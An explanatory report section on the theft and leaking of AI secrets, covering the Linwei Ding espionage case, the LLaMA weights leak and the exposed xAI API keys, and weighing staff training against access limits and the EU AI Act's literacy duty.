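Documented cases show how people lost control of AI secrets, but companies don't disclose every incident. Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* covers a vendor's survey in which 53% of organisations admitted withholding reports of breaches because they feared a backlash. In the same survey, 31% didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year.

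The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account, mostly between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. They did not include model weights, but an employee with access to weights could steal them in the same way.

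Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it into PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection. He knew what he was doing, so there was no mistake for training to correct. In December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made him seem to be at work while he was in China. If that employee had been trained to refuse and report such a request, Ding might have been exposed sooner, but he had already done most of the copying by then.

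The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights came from outside the company. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then run the models without Meta's permission. Training Meta's staff would not have reached the outside researchers, and those who had accepted the licence already knew it forbade sharing. Meta's staff could have changed the policy decision to send complete copies to so many people.

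Much less is known about the intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, and had taken details of how it worked. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement. The newspaper didn't explain how the hacker got in, so its report doesn't show whether an employee made a mistake. Employees could have kept sensitive designs out of a widely shared forum, but engineers need somewhere to discuss their work.

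Training has the clearest role in a case of leaked credentials. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) warns that a single misconfiguration can expose credentials, and a single careless upload can do the same. In May 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that an xAI employee had published an API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key let anyone query at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to be made for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such keys, had warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

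Someone with the key could have started extracting models that had no public interface. A trained employee could have kept the key out of the code, or at least cancelled it on the day of the warning. Software could also have blocked the upload, and a key that expired after a week would have been useless for most of those two months. Training only xAI's own staff would not have prevented a second leak, reported by KrebsOnSecurity in July 2025, in which a US government employee published code containing an xAI key.

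Cases like these show how thefts happened, but not how often training prevents them. Suppose one company faces 100 attempts and its trained staff stop 90, while another faces 10 and its untrained staff stop none. Both companies suffer 10 thefts, so their public records look the same. An employee who deletes a deceptive email or refuses to lend a badge rarely makes the news, and nobody publishes the number of attempts.

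### Where training fits among stronger controls

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report on the theft of weights, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) describe 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, and five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might withstand the most capable governments. Some of the attacks work through people, including social engineering (tricking someone into giving access), bribery and extortion. Awareness training is most relevant to social engineering, because an employee who takes a bribe already knows they are helping an attacker.

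The report names eight urgent priorities for leading AI companies. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and making it harder to extract them through the interfaces that use them. The report also recommends insider-threat programmes, which look for signs that an employee is stealing or under pressure. General awareness training isn't one of the eight priorities, although insider-threat programmes may well train colleagues to report warning signs. These programmes also rely on monitoring and background checks.

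Reducing the number of people with access can reduce risk far more than training them. In the previous section's example of an attacker who emails 20 engineers, training lowered the chance of at least one click only from 95% to 92%. If the company instead gives only five engineers access and trains none of them, the chance falls to 52%. Training those five lowers it further, to 47%.

This calculation assumes that engineers click as often as hospital staff, and it doesn't cover the most determined attackers, who could choose another route. But limiting access, unlike phishing training, also reduces the number of people an attacker could bribe.

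### What users should know

Users can expose a model's answers and their own secrets without attacking anything. Panfilov and colleagues found such leaks in published session logs, so users should remove the encrypted blocks before posting a log and cancel any key that appeared in the session.

Given Anthropic's allegations about resold conversations, people who use a model through a reseller should assume that the reseller can read and keep everything they send. They can avoid this risk by going directly to the provider, or reduce it by leaving out confidential documents and passwords.

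Neither Panfilov and colleagues nor Anthropic tested whether warning users about these risks changes what they do. Warnings may do more to stop people from publishing passwords in logs than to stop them from using resellers. People who publish a password have usually made a mistake and would be glad to know. But a warning doesn't remove the reasons for using a reseller, which may be a lower price or living where the provider doesn't sell access.

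The closest experimental evidence is the 15-month phishing trial, in which a notice above a suspicious email cut clicks by almost two-thirds. A similar notice when someone uploads a session log might help, but publishing a file is a different decision from opening an email. Software that automatically removes encrypted blocks would protect users who ignore the notice.

Reassurances about security can also mislead people. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed practitioners about downloading shared models, which can contain malicious code. It found a gap between the perceived and actual security of the sharing methods, and examined how the platforms' claims shaped those perceptions. A reseller's promise of privacy could similarly mislead customers.

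### The AI literacy duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act introduced a legal duty on training. Article 4, in the version that began to apply in February 2025, required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. Companies had to consider people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they used the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy, so the wording in force may have changed.

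How far either version covers security depends on what AI literacy means. The Act defined it in 2024 as the skills and knowledge that let people deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Those risks could include extraction and leaked conversations, but the definition doesn't mention security. A company could plausibly have met the duty with a course on bias and wrong answers that left out model theft.

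Other parts of the Act deal with security more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. An explanatory passage on that duty mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing the weights, controlling physical and digital access, and adopting operational security measures. Staff training could be one of those measures, but the passage doesn't mention it specifically.
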